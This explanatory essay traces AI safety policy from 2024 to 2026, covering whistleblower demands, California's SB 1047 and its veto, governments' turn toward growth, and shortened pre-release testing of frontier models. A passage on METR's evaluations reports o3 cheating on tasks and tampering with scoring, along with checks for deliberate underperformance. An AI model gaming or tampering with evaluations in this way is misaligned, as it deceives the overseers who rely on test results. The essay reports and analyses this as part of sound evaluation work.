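On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

The signatories argued that companies know far more than anyone else about the dangers of their models and have only weak duties to share it. Employees could fill the gap, but ordinary whistleblower law protects people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks in question broke no law. They asked companies to accept four principles:

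- Companies would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, or punish such criticism by withholding vested pay.
- They would give staff a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
- They would let current and former staff raise concerns with those bodies or with the public, as long as trade secrets stayed protected.
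- They would not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The fourth is the most demanding. The signatories accepted that staff should first use a proper internal and external channel where there is one, but said that employees should remain free to go public until one exists.

OpenAI had withdrawn most of its non-disparagement clauses two weeks earlier, which met part of the first principle. Its anonymous hotline partly met the second, though the signatories also wanted a channel that reached regulators and independent experts. Neither the hotline nor the new exit terms offered the protection in the fourth principle. A spokeswoman said the company was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial".

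Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) pointed out how little the signatories alleged. In the New York Times article that accompanied the letter, Kokotajlo accused OpenAI of "recklessly racing", but his one specific example was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in Bing without proper testing. Microsoft denied it. As Platformer acknowledged, confidentiality agreements may explain the lack of detail, but without details nobody can check the allegations. The signatories also didn't speak for most of the staff. The vast majority of OpenAI's employees had threatened to resign in November 2023 unless Altman came back. But many of them stood to make a great deal of money if he did, so their loyalty is poor evidence that the safety work was sound.

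The letter and the reporting on exit agreements got Congress's attention. Whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, that OpenAI's agreements were illegally restrictive. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, raised their complaint in a letter to Altman because he feared the agreements were stopping staff from going to regulators (Grassley, 2024). A week later, two Democrats, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan, asked the company about its whistleblower protections (Warren and Trahan, 2024). OpenAI gave assurances in response, but the letters imposed no new duties on it. By then, California's legislature was considering a bill that would have imposed some and given whistleblowers at the largest developers legal protection.

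### What SB 1047 required

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The final text covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations at a cost of more than $100 million, and versions of those models that another developer had modified with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations at a cost of more than $10 million. The bill was aimed at the next generation of models, since none on the market was publicly known to have crossed the first threshold.

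The duties concerned "critical harms", which the bill defined as mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, and comparable disasters, including some caused by a model acting with little human supervision. Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft, write and publish a safety protocol, and be able to shut down every copy it controlled. Before release, the developer would have had to test whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm. The bill would have prohibited release if an unreasonable risk remained. From 2026, an independent auditor would have checked compliance every year, and developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the attorney general.

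The bill would have turned much of the Seoul promise into law. Developers would still have written their own protocols, but a court could have judged whether they had taken "reasonable care", including when a company raised its own threshold to release a model.

The liability rule was narrower than many opponents suggested. A developer was not automatically liable when someone misused its model. The attorney general had to show that the developer had violated the bill, and could seek civil penalties only if the violation had caused death, injury, or damage to or theft of property, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training for a first violation, and 30% for later ones. For a model that cost $100 million to train, the first penalty would be at most $10 million, which is small compared with the value of reaching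 the market first. Courts could also award damages, which could have been far larger after a catastrophe. The bill gave victims no new right to sue, but they kept any claims they had under existing law.

### The campaign and the amendments

The Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm sponsored the bill with Economic Security California Action and the youth group Encode Justice. Hinton, Bengio, Russell and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA supported it, and Musk endorsed it late in the campaign. More than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking Governor Gavin Newsom to approve it.

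Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, along with the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the state's Chamber of Commerce. OpenAI argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models, and that a state law might drive engineers and companies out of California. Wiener answered that Congress had passed nothing, and that OpenAI's letter did not criticise any provision of the bill. Kokotajlo and William Saunders, two of the right-to-warn signatories, wrote that their former employer's opposition disappointed but did not surprise them.

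The opposition also included people who weren't selling AI models. Eight Democratic members of Congress from California urged a veto, and the former House speaker Nancy Pelosi called the bill "ill informed". Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, worried about its effect on academics and on open models, whose weights anyone can download and modify. The concern about open models has a basis in the bill's text, because if someone spent less than $10 million altering one, the original developer remained responsible for taking reasonable care over what the altered version might do. Civil society was not united behind the bill either. Mozilla, which had signed the letter against the closed summit at Bletchley, shared the concern about open models.

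In August Wiener accepted several changes, some of which Anthropic had asked for. He dropped a proposed new state agency and the threat of perjury charges for false statements to it. He replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with the more familiar standard of reasonable care, and restricted the penalties that could be imposed before any harm had occurred. He also added the $10 million threshold for modified models. Anthropic then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, without quite endorsing it. OpenAI, Google and Meta remained opposed.

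The Senate passed an earlier version of the bill by 32 votes to 1 in May. The Assembly approved the amended version by 48 to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate accepted the changes the next day by 30 to 9.

### Newsom's reasons

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he objected to the bill's design.

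Newsom's main objection was that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He was right that the bill could miss dangerous models. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the computing threshold, but the $100 million cost floor would have stayed, so a dangerous model that cost less would have been exempt. This was a weaker reason for a veto, because a law that misses some dangerous models still covers others, and Newsom could have asked for a wider bill. The cost floor was there to spare start-ups and universities, which opponents said the bill would hurt.

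Newsom also wrote that the bill applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of a large model, whether or not it was used in a high-risk setting. He was right that the duties applied whatever the model's use, but they fell on its developer, once per model with yearly reviews, and only in relation to critical harms. A shop that used the model to answer customers' questions would have had no duties under the bill. For the harms the bill covered, the setting also matters less than Newsom implied, since a model that can help someone make a pathogen is dangerous even if the company sells it as a writing assistant. His argument is stronger for discrimination, because regulating by use might have helped a job applicant rejected by a biased system, while SB 1047 would not have.

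Finally, he said that regulation should rest on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing. The bill would have produced some of that evidence by requiring tests, audits and incident reports. It is odd to wait for better evidence before requiring companies to collect it, though a legislature can reasonably want to know more before it writes a threshold like 10²⁶ into law.

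Wiener said the veto left companies building extremely powerful technology with no binding restrictions from American policymakers. Many of the bill's supporters also concluded that companies that had welcomed regulation in general would fight it once it carried penalties. OpenAI, Google and Meta had signed the Seoul commitments in May, and by August all three opposed a bill that would have made similar promises enforceable. Their objections to this bill may have been sincere, but in 2023 they had accepted that their White House commitments were a stopgap until legislation arrived.

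The veto is weaker evidence that safety lost priority in government. It removed no existing protection. Large majorities in both chambers had voted for stricter rules than the companies wanted. Newsom had also signed 17 other bills on generative AI in the previous month, on subjects including deepfakes and training data disclosure. He asked a group of academics that included Li to advise on a replacement, and exactly a year after the veto he signed SB 53, a narrower transparency law that Wiener had also written.

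## 2025: governments turn from safety to growth and competition

Less than four months after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the federal government dropped the few duties it had placed on the developers of the largest models. President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office, 20 January 2025, and signed a replacement three days later. The new order, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), made it the country's policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and used the word "safe" only once, when citing the title of Biden's order.

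Revoking Biden's order ended its reporting requirements. Those requirements had never restricted releases, and writing a report takes little time compared with training a model, so the government gave up information without making companies much faster.

The replacement order had less immediate effect. It told officials to review agencies' actions under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind any that hindered US dominance in AI. Officials had 60 days to revise two memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI, and 180 days to write an action plan.

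### The Paris summit

Governments met in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025 for the AI Action Summit, the third in a series that began with the UK's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley. "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety," Vice President JD Vance told the audience, according to The Spectator's *JD Vance’s full speech on AI and the EU*. He wanted to talk about "AI opportunity" instead, and said that nobody would win the future "by hand-wringing about safety". *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025), a summary by the law firm Mintz, lists his four priorities: keeping American AI the world's gold standard, avoiding excessive regulation, removing ideological bias from AI, and making its growth good for workers.

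The speech changed no rules, but it showed other governments what the United States would no longer support. Some commentators welcomed it for that reason. R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised Vance for rejecting European-style precaution in favour of "permissionless innovation", the idea that people should be free to try a technology without first seeking a regulator's approval.

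Fifty-eight countries, the European Union and the African Union signed the summit's closing statement, according to Business Standard (2025), but the United States and the UK refused. The statement still called for AI to be "human rights based, human-centric, ethical, safe, secure", according to the copy on the website of the Prime Minister of Canada. The refusals alone are weak evidence of a turn away from safety, because a government may refuse to sign a statement it finds either too demanding or too weak. The free-expression group ARTICLE 19 did not share Vance's views, but its *In the rush to embrace AI, do not sacrifice human rights* (2025) criticised the statement's language on human rights as weak and generic.

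The money announced in Paris was a more substantial change. French organisers hoped the summit would attract investment to Europe's AI sector, according to Associated Press' *JD Vance rails against 'excessive regulation' of AI at Paris summit* (2025). President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in France, and the European Commission launched a plan to raise €200 billion, including €20 billion for very large computing centres. These sums are far larger than the £100 million the UK put into its testing taskforce in 2023, but much of the money was private and would probably not have gone to safety testing otherwise.

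Civil society groups had complained before Bletchley that governments were worrying about the wrong risks, but ARTICLE 19 complained that governments at the Paris summit were hardly discussing risks. It said the summit concentrated on private uses of AI and neglected its use by welfare offices, border agencies and police forces, where mistakes can deprive people of their rights. It also said the summit had amplified industry and sidelined civil society, which faced financial barriers and opaque invitation processes. This complaint of exclusion is much the same as in 2023, but it is harder to check because ARTICLE 19 gave no count of who attended.

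### New names for the safety institutes

Soon after the Paris summit, the UK renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) acknowledges that the change was partly cosmetic. But the institute also announced that it would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech", although in 2023 it had pledged to study bias and misinformation. It therefore dropped the rights groups' concerns from its work but continued to test for dangerous capabilities.

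The United States went further a few months later, when it renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and gave it the job of guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". That job can conflict with testing, because a finding that an American model is dangerous would give foreign regulators a reason to restrict it.

An institute's budget and the number of models it tests would be better measures of its priorities than its name. There are signs that the work continued. Kraus reports that several institutes were testing for AI threats together, and that the British and Canadian institutes had signed a cooperation agreement. Canada had launched its institute only in November 2024.

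In the first half of 2025 the European Commission withdrew its proposed AI liability directive, which would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to claim compensation. Nobody lost an existing right, since the proposal had never become law. Even so, the Commission had abandoned a substantive protection. (The later dispute over the Commission's Digital Omnibus concerned rules already in force or due to start.)

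Other proposals stalled for different reasons. The UK repeatedly postponed its AI bill but published an AI Opportunities Action Plan. Canada's bill died because Parliament was prorogued before finishing it (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025, *Aiming for AI Interoperability*). Only the British delay suggests a change of priorities, a difference that simply counting failed bills would obscure.

### Counting the word "safety"

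In June 2025 the G7 leaders met in Alberta and issued a Statement on AI for Prosperity. Kraus found that the word "safety" does not appear in it. The leaders mentioned the strain that AI puts on power grids and the risk that some people would be left out of the technological revolution, but not deepfake fraud or biological threats.

Kraus compared the statement with earlier G7 documents. AI was first mentioned in a 1982 speech by the French president François Mitterrand, then rarely until 2016. Texts from the next few years were mostly enthusiastic. The 2023 code of conduct, which followed ChatGPT's release, included provisions on testing for biological threats and on models that copy themselves. In 2024 the leaders invited Pope Francis, who called for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. Kraus concludes that the G7 has moved from enthusiasm to concern and back to enthusiasm.

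The count overstates the change, because a code of conduct for developers will naturally contain more about safety than a statement on prosperity. The G7's 2018 Charlevoix vision for AI is a fairer comparison, because it also stressed benefits. In it, the leaders promised to encourage industry to address safety, security, liability and bias. The 2025 text contains less about safety than the Charlevoix vision, so Kraus's conclusion holds, although the drop is smaller than the one from 2023.

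The leaders did not withdraw the code of conduct either. In February 2025 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development had launched a new framework for monitoring how companies apply the code. Reporting is voluntary, and a search of the leaders' statement would not find the framework.

Word counts can also miss a retreat from safety. In 2025 NATO published the summary of a plan to adopt new technologies within 24 months of identifying a need. The summary described some procedural risks as "an inherent part of innovation and rapid adoption". A search for "risk" would find the word but would not show that NATO was accepting more risk.

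*Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (Pérez-Urbina, 2025) took a more systematic approach to the writing of people who run and finance the industry. The "doctrine" is excessive trust in technology to solve social problems. Pérez-Urbina identified 19 powerful executives and investors, gathered 32 of their essays, opinion pieces and book chapters, and kept two texts from each of the seven who had engaged most with the subject. The 14 texts date from 2017 to 2025.

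Pérez-Urbina labelled sentences, for example as promising a utopian future or acknowledging a risk. Each label counts for one or two points, and a text's score is its pro-technology points per 1,000 words minus its critical points. Five of the seven executives scored higher in their later text. Google's Sundar Pichai moved from slightly critical in 2020 to strongly pro-technology in 2025, while Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman became more critical. Thirteen of the texts acknowledged risks, and all thirteen then justified, managed or resolved them in a pro-technology way. The most critical and most enthusiastic texts both came after ChatGPT, so the executives' views had also diverged.

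The study has only two texts per person, so it cannot show a trend in anyone's beliefs. Pérez-Urbina warns that the occasion and the audience may explain a change in tone.

The scoring rules are a bigger problem for anyone who wants to use the study as evidence of neglect. Suppose a 1,000-word essay has five sentences that each name a danger and five that each propose a technical test for it. The dangers would earn 5 critical points and the tests 10 pro-technology points, so the essay would score +5 even though it is entirely about safety. A rights group that distrusts technical fixes may find this score useful, but a campaigner who wants more testing of dangerous models should not.

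### The AI Action Plan

In July 2025, the White House published the plan Trump had ordered. The public had submitted more than 8,700 comments, according to Faveri and colleagues. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, quotes the largest developers' requests. OpenAI proposed a voluntary partnership with the government and complained about a patchwork of state rules. Google wanted federal preemption of state laws on frontier models. Anthropic asked the government to remove barriers to rapid deployment, but also wanted federal agencies to be able to assess any powerful AI system quickly.

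One section of the plan was titled "Remove Red Tape and Onerous Regulation". Another passage said that "too many" international efforts had promoted burdensome rules. Kraus notes that the plan did address some AI risks. The plan also recommended removing references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the Commerce Department's AI Risk Management Framework. The framework is voluntary, so deleting them would not repeal any law, but it would remove those subjects from a checklist that many organisations use.

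In *Why regulation is essential to tame tech's rush for AI*, Khandhadai (2025) of the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre accused the administration of dismantling safeguards for workers and users and of fast-tracking data centres regardless of environmental damage. Khandhadai proposed a law that would require companies and investors to look for risks and reduce them before a product reaches the market, as car makers already must, because the technology changes too fast for legislators to predict every misuse. SB 1047 rested on a similar idea but covered only catastrophes, whereas Khandhadai's version would include exploited workers and discriminatory hiring tools.

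"Dismantling" fairly describes the direction of policy for rights groups, though it is too strong for a plan that agencies still had to carry out. Rights groups had lost more by then than campaigners on catastrophic risk. The British institute had dropped bias from its work, and the White House wanted social harms removed from its framework, but both governments still had a body to test frontier models.

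### New Delhi and the International AI Safety Report

India hosted the next summit in New Delhi in February 2026 and named it the AI Impact Summit. Organisers planned to showcase the second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) there. The report reviews the evidence on advanced AI and originated in a request governments made at Bletchley.

Two ministers wrote forewords to the report. Kanishka Narayan, the British minister, wrote about adoption, prosperity and growth, and used the word "safety" only in the name of the report and his own job title. India's Ashwini Vaishnaw called safety and security "critical priorities" and described the world's risk management as still immature. He added that for India and the Global South, safety is closely tied to inclusion and the readiness of institutions. Forewords are not binding, but India, the host of a summit on "impact",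 was more direct about danger than Britain, which had started the summit series.

The report is some of the best evidence that international safety work survived 2025. More than 100 experts contributed, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated people to its advisory panel. The published list of nominators includes China but not the United States. Staff from the UK's renamed institute helped run the secretariat. Bengio and colleagues also found that several companies had added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

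The second edition, however, covers only risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. The first, in January 2025, also covered bias, environmental damage, privacy and copyright. The second leaves the broader concerns to others, including a United Nations scientific panel. That may be a sensible division of labour, and it is consistent with the British institute's decision to stop working on bias.

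Dobbe (2025) argues in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* that even the first edition was too narrow. Engineers who study accidents treat safety as a property of a whole system, including its operators, managers and rules. A model that reads scans accurately can still harm patients if a hospital gives its doctors no time to check the results. Dobbe found that the first edition recognised this approach in its main text but left it out of the executive summary, the part officials are most likely to read.

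About 30 civil society organisations, including Mozilla and the African Centre for Technology Studies, reviewed a draft of the second edition, as did 18 companies. As at Bletchley, the civil society label was applied loosely. The list of reviewers puts NASSCOM, India's software industry association, under civil society and includes no trade unions. Reviewing a draft gives an organisation no say in what governments decide at a summit.

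In the United States, new safeguards came mainly from the states. Kraus counts 18 new California laws and mentions Texas's Responsible AI Governance Act and a Utah law on mental health chatbots. But most state bills concerned the government's own use of AI, according to Faveri and colleagues. Colorado had already passed a law that would require developers and users of AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, but it was under revision before it took effect. Governor Jared Polis, who had signed it, came to support federal preemption of state AI laws, including Colorado's. Even so, SB 53 was signed in September, and American AI companies arguably faced more binding duties at the end of 2025 than at the start.

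### Governments that had put growth first all along

Iluobe and Selvan (2026) suggest in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation* that many African governments never gave AI safety priority, although the complaint that governments have turned away from it assumes they once did. The researchers read 35 speeches, press releases and public statements issued between 2023 and 2026 by ten countries and the African Union, and rated the AI strategies of 13 countries and the Union.

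All 14 strategies got the top rating for their emphasis on development. Six got the lowest rating for safety, and only Nigeria's and Morocco's got the highest. The dangers that governments discussed were mostly immediate, such as disinformation, bias and lost jobs. Governments paid little attention to concentrated power or to very capable systems that people might be unable to control. Ethiopia's strategy scored fairly well on safety, but speeches by the country's leaders scored low. Prime Minister Abiy Ahmed said in 2026, "Our Slumber Worries Me More Than AI."

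One explanation is that safety is a luxury for a country that still lacks reliable electricity. Iluobe and Selvan partly agree but point out that some of the harms have already occurred. During Kenya's 2022 election, for example, doctored audio clips and automated accounts helped inflame ethnic tensions. They also suspect that large technology companies influence which problems governments take seriously.

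The researchers chose a small number of texts mainly about AI and could not include others because of language barriers. They rated what governments announced, which may differ from what those governments did. The study has no earlier period for comparison, so it cannot show that safety lost priority in Africa. It does show that the priorities Vance announced in Paris were already common in countries with very different reasons for holding them.

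### Why governments changed

Kraus considers the change of US administration a major cause. Biden's officials had led much of the international work on AI risks, and the G7 code drew heavily on the White House commitments. Trump's officials disliked that work, partly because they resented foreign rules that fell on American technology companies, and Trump threatened tariffs in response to some of those rules. Some Republicans also saw "AI safety" as a polite name for left-wing social policy. Kraus concedes that the term sometimes covers disputed subjects such as misinformation and diversity, and argues that the administration may therefore distrust every discussion of AI risk. Allies who wanted to avoid a quarrel with Washington then had a reason to avoid the subject.

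This explains the American decisions well and the G7 statement fairly well, but France had turned earlier. It had proposed extending the EU's AI Act to general-purpose models. Eighteen months later, in late 2023, it joined Germany and Italy in opposing those rules, which would have bound French companies, and arguing that companies should regulate themselves. At about the same time, it endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of catastrophic harm but was not binding.

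Industry lobbying and investment both help explain the French turn. The French start-up Mistral had raised €105 million in June 2023. Cédric O, a co-founder of Mistral and former French secretary of state for digital affairs, warned that the Act "could kill Mistral". Much richer companies lobbied too. This pressure is hard to separate from honest optimism, because the commercial success that paid for lobbyists also gave ministers evidence that AI was useful. Pérez-Urbina notes that innovation was already on the official agenda by the Seoul summit of May 2024.

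Rivalry with China is older still. In the autumn of 2024, while Biden was president, a congressional commission recommended a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to reach advanced AI first. The pressure grew in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model and Nvidia's shares suffered record losses. But rivalry leads a government to drop safety rules only if it also believes that safeguards will make it lose. In his farewell address, Biden insisted that America must lead China in AI, but he also warned that AI without safeguards could create new threats.

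### The "regulation sacrifice"

Abiri, a law professor, calls that belief the "regulation sacrifice". Its supporters hold that each month gained adds more to national security than oversight would, so a country should win first and write the rules afterwards. Abiri argues that this makes sense only if the lead lasts, the rules would slow developers enough to matter, and reaching the frontier first makes the country safer on balance.

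There is fairly strong evidence against a lasting American lead in AI. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 during 2024. MMLU exaggerates the convergence, since a model near full marks has no room to pull ahead. But the gap narrowed even though the United States had roughly ten times China's AI computing capacity, because knowledge spreads through published models, leaks and researchers who change jobs.

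The rapid spread of AI capabilities also weakens the case for purely national rules. If a hostile group can get the same capability from another country a few months later, a strict American law may only delay the danger. Abiri proposes international coordination, but rivalry between countries has so far kept it weak.

Abiri is less convincing on whether rules slow developers down. Abiri's first example is the British financial regulator's "sandbox", which lets firms try out products under supervision and cut the average time to authorisation by 40%. The second is the review of new drugs in the United States, where the median time fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after a series of reforms. Both examples show that regulators can become faster, but Vance wanted less regulation, and they do not show that a well-run review is as fast as no review.

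Chinese regulators held back Baidu's ERNIE Bot for about six months while they completed a mandatory security assessment. Abiri cites this to refute the idea that Chinese developers face no rules. But the example also weakens Abiri's argument, because if a lead lasts only months, a six-month review could use up all of it.

Governments that want lighter rules have a reasonable argument about cost. Vance warned that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off", and Abiri accepts that bad rules do damage. The Dodd-Frank Act, passed after the 2008 financial crisis, raised American banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year and hurt small banks most. But the argument is much stronger against broad compliance rules than against the reporting requirement Trump revoked, since the developers would probably have run the tests anyway.

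To test the claim about security, Abiri uses three time horizons that Amodei set out for the US Senate in July 2023:

- **Near term, about a year:** The main dangers are disinformation and cyberattacks. Labels that trace an image to its source, disclosure of how platforms rank posts, and legal liability could all help, but Abiri argues that they depend on regulation. Companies had promised some of these features in 2023 and delivered them patchily.
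- **Medium term, one to three years:** AI could help many more people to make biological weapons. Governments would need to assess models before release and screen orders for synthetic DNA.
- **Long term, beyond three years:** Systems might match or exceed human abilities. A country that skipped safety work to build one first might not be able to control it.

On Amodei's timeline, the long term began in July 2026. The near-term case is the easiest for a government to rebut, because a foreign propagandist can use a model that adds no label, although rules for platforms would still limit how far the propaganda spreads. The medium-term case is stronger, because it is hard to see how a country becomes safer by checking less carefully whether its own models can help someone make a pathogen.

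The case for racing is strongest in the long term. If the first country to build a superhuman system gained a decisive advantage, a lead of only a few months would be enough. Abiri replies that rushing also makes the winner more likely to lose control of the system, and then both countries would lose.

The disagreement is over how much racing raises the risk of losing control of AI, and how bad a rival's victory would be by comparison. Suppose, using invented numbers, that skipping safety work raises a country's chance of being first from 50% to 70%, but raises the chance that the winner loses control, whoever it is, from 5% to 15%. The chance that a rival wins and keeps control falls by 22 percentage points, while the chance of losing control rises by 10. Racing is then worthwhile only if a rival's victory would be at least 45% as bad as a loss of control. An official who thinks these systems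 will be easy to control expects racing to add almost no risk of losing control, and so has a reason to race even against a mildly threatening rival.

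## 2024 and 2025: shorter testing, late safety reports and unkept company promises

A developer can reason about testing much as those officials reason about rules. If it expects to find few problems, it may see time spent testing as an advantage to its rivals. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had been shortening its testing. Eight people, all OpenAI staff or outside testers, told the newspaper that they now got "just days" to evaluate a new model, when they would once have expected months.

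### Days instead of months

Critics have most often compared the testing of newer models with that of GPT-4, released in March 2023. According to Jikguard's *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025), a repost of a ZDNet article, the sources said OpenAI had allowed six months to test GPT-4, and that testers had found worrying capabilities only after two. If so, a one-week test would have made GPT-4 look safer than it was. Shortly before the release of o3, a stronger model that reasons at length before it answers, the sources expected to have less than a week to test it. "We had more thorough safety testing when [the technology] was less important," said one person testing o3.

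The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* describes two other complaints from the sources, both about the tests themselves. The first was about fine-tuning, which means training a copy of a model further on specialised data, as a determined attacker might. OpenAI had committed to checking how dangerous its models become after fine-tuning, but according to the newspaper, it had done this only with older, weaker models. For example, the safety report for o3-mini gave a fine-tuning result for GPT-4o and none for newer models. The second complaint was that testers often examined "checkpoints", unfinished versions of a model that OpenAI then kept changing.

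OpenAI disputed the conclusion more than the facts. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had struck "a good balance" between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI said that automation had made testing faster, that the checkpoints were almost identical to the released models, and that no common standard required fine-tuning tests. Automation is a good reason for shorter testing when a computer can run and score the tests, but a weaker one when human experts have to probe the model slowly, which apparently took two months to produce results with GPT-4. The lack of a common standard doesn't explain why OpenAI would leave out a test it had said it would run.

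All eight sources were anonymous. The named critic in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* was Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI a year earlier. He complained mainly that no law required developers to tell the public what their models could do. But some of the story can be compared with what companies and evaluators have published. OpenAI wrote in its safety report for o3 that METR, a non-profit evaluator, had worked on early versions of o3 and a smaller model for 15 days, and that the American and British safety institutes had also had early access. Fifteen days is longer than "under a week" but far shorter than six months, and other testers may well have had less time than METR.

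*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, collects the published testing periods for other models. An AI model did the research and miclchen spot-checked it, so small errors are possible.

| Model | Launch | Outside tester | Published period |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Various experts | About 10 weeks before launch (inferred) |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
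| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About a week |
| o3 | April 2025 | METR | 15 days |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Under a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
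| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

The figures broadly support the claim that testing time fell from months to days, but the shortest periods came before the newspaper's story. METR had the least time with OpenAI's models in September 2024 and February 2025. By the time the story appeared, METR was getting longer, and it got three weeks with GPT-5. The earlier figure of six months is also uncertain, because OpenAI never published how long outside experts had GPT-4. It began recruiting them about seven months before the model's launch, which is compatible with six months of testing.

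OpenAI was also releasing models more often. In 2025 METR had about eight weeks in total with the four OpenAI models in the table. If each model was a modest step beyond the last, some of what testers learned about one would apply to the next. This is probably the best defence of short testing, but it doesn't cover a danger that takes two months with a single model to find, because no tester had any of these models for that long before release.

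Anthropic, which presents itself as the cautious company, gave testers some of the shortest periods. It described its arrangement with them for Claude Sonnet 4.5 as "fairly short notice". The evaluator Apollo Research declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because the necessary experiments would have taken significant time to develop, and Anthropic released the model without one. The effect of haste is usually harder to see, because a hurried test usually produces some result and readers can't tell what a longer one would have found.

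The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models says that at least 20 business days of testing are appropriate for most serious risks. Among recent models, only GPT-5 comes close. METR first received it exactly four weeks before launch, although its evaluation took three. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) explain that with more time, evaluators can write tests for the particular model, find the faults in those tests and run them again. This makes them less likely to miss a dangerous capability or to report one that isn't there. The researchers accept that longer testing takes up the developer's staff time and may disrupt its release schedule, and they think basic access may be enough for a minor update.

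### Less time, better access

A safety test depends on the evaluator's access to the model as well as on time. "Black-box" access lets an evaluator put questions to a model and read the answers. "Grey-box" access adds some view of the model's internal workings, and "white-box" access opens all of them and lets the evaluator retrain a copy. Charnock and colleagues found that outsiders mostly get black-box access, with little technical information and days rather than weeks to work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), published the same month, similarly describes access as dependent on the developer's discretion and only rarely available more than a few weeks before launch.

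METR's work for OpenAI nevertheless became more thorough during 2025. When it tested o3, METR caught the model cheating in roughly 1% of its attempts. In one exercise on speeding up code, o3 tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs. METR saw no sign in o3's answers that it was deliberately hiding abilities, but warned that answers alone might not reveal this. Four months later, METR could use AI to review GPT-5's private reasoning, and it concluded that deliberate underperformance was unlikely. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions about whether the test results could be misleading. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) called the GPT-5 evaluation "a big step forward".

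OpenAI says it has also given some outside groups versions of its models with fewer safeguards, so that they can measure what a model is able to do, including tasks it would normally refuse. METR (2026) had such a version, along with the model's raw reasoning, for its June 2026 review of GPT-5.6 Sol. But METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published, so readers can't tell whether OpenAI asked for anything to be removed.

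The criticism that testing has become shorter is largely right if the comparison is with 2023, but it is wrong, or at least too simple, for the period between late 2024 and the summer of 2025, when OpenAI gave one evaluator more time and more to examine.

### Safety reports that came after the product

Outsiders can more easily tell when a safety report was published than when a test was run. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 and advertised it as leading common benchmarks "by meaningful margins", but published no safety report that day. Fortune (2025) called this a breach of Google's 2023 promise to the White House to publish reports on significant new models. Google's own advertising would make it hard to argue that the model was too weak for the promise to apply.

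Google explained, as TIME later recounted, that the release was "experimental". Tulsee Doshi, the head of product for Gemini, said the company had already run safety tests and would publish the results when the finished version came out. An experimental release was meant to make a model available in a limited way so that Google could collect feedback and improve it. But days before she said this, Google had given the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users. If a release on that scale can count as experimental, a company could delay any safety report for as long as it kept the label.

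Google published the first report on 16 April, 22 days after the release. The report was eight pages long, with a brief section on safety. On 28 April, 34 days after the release, Google added a 17-page document with the results of particular tests. It concluded that the model had become significantly better at hacking, among other things, but was not yet dangerous.

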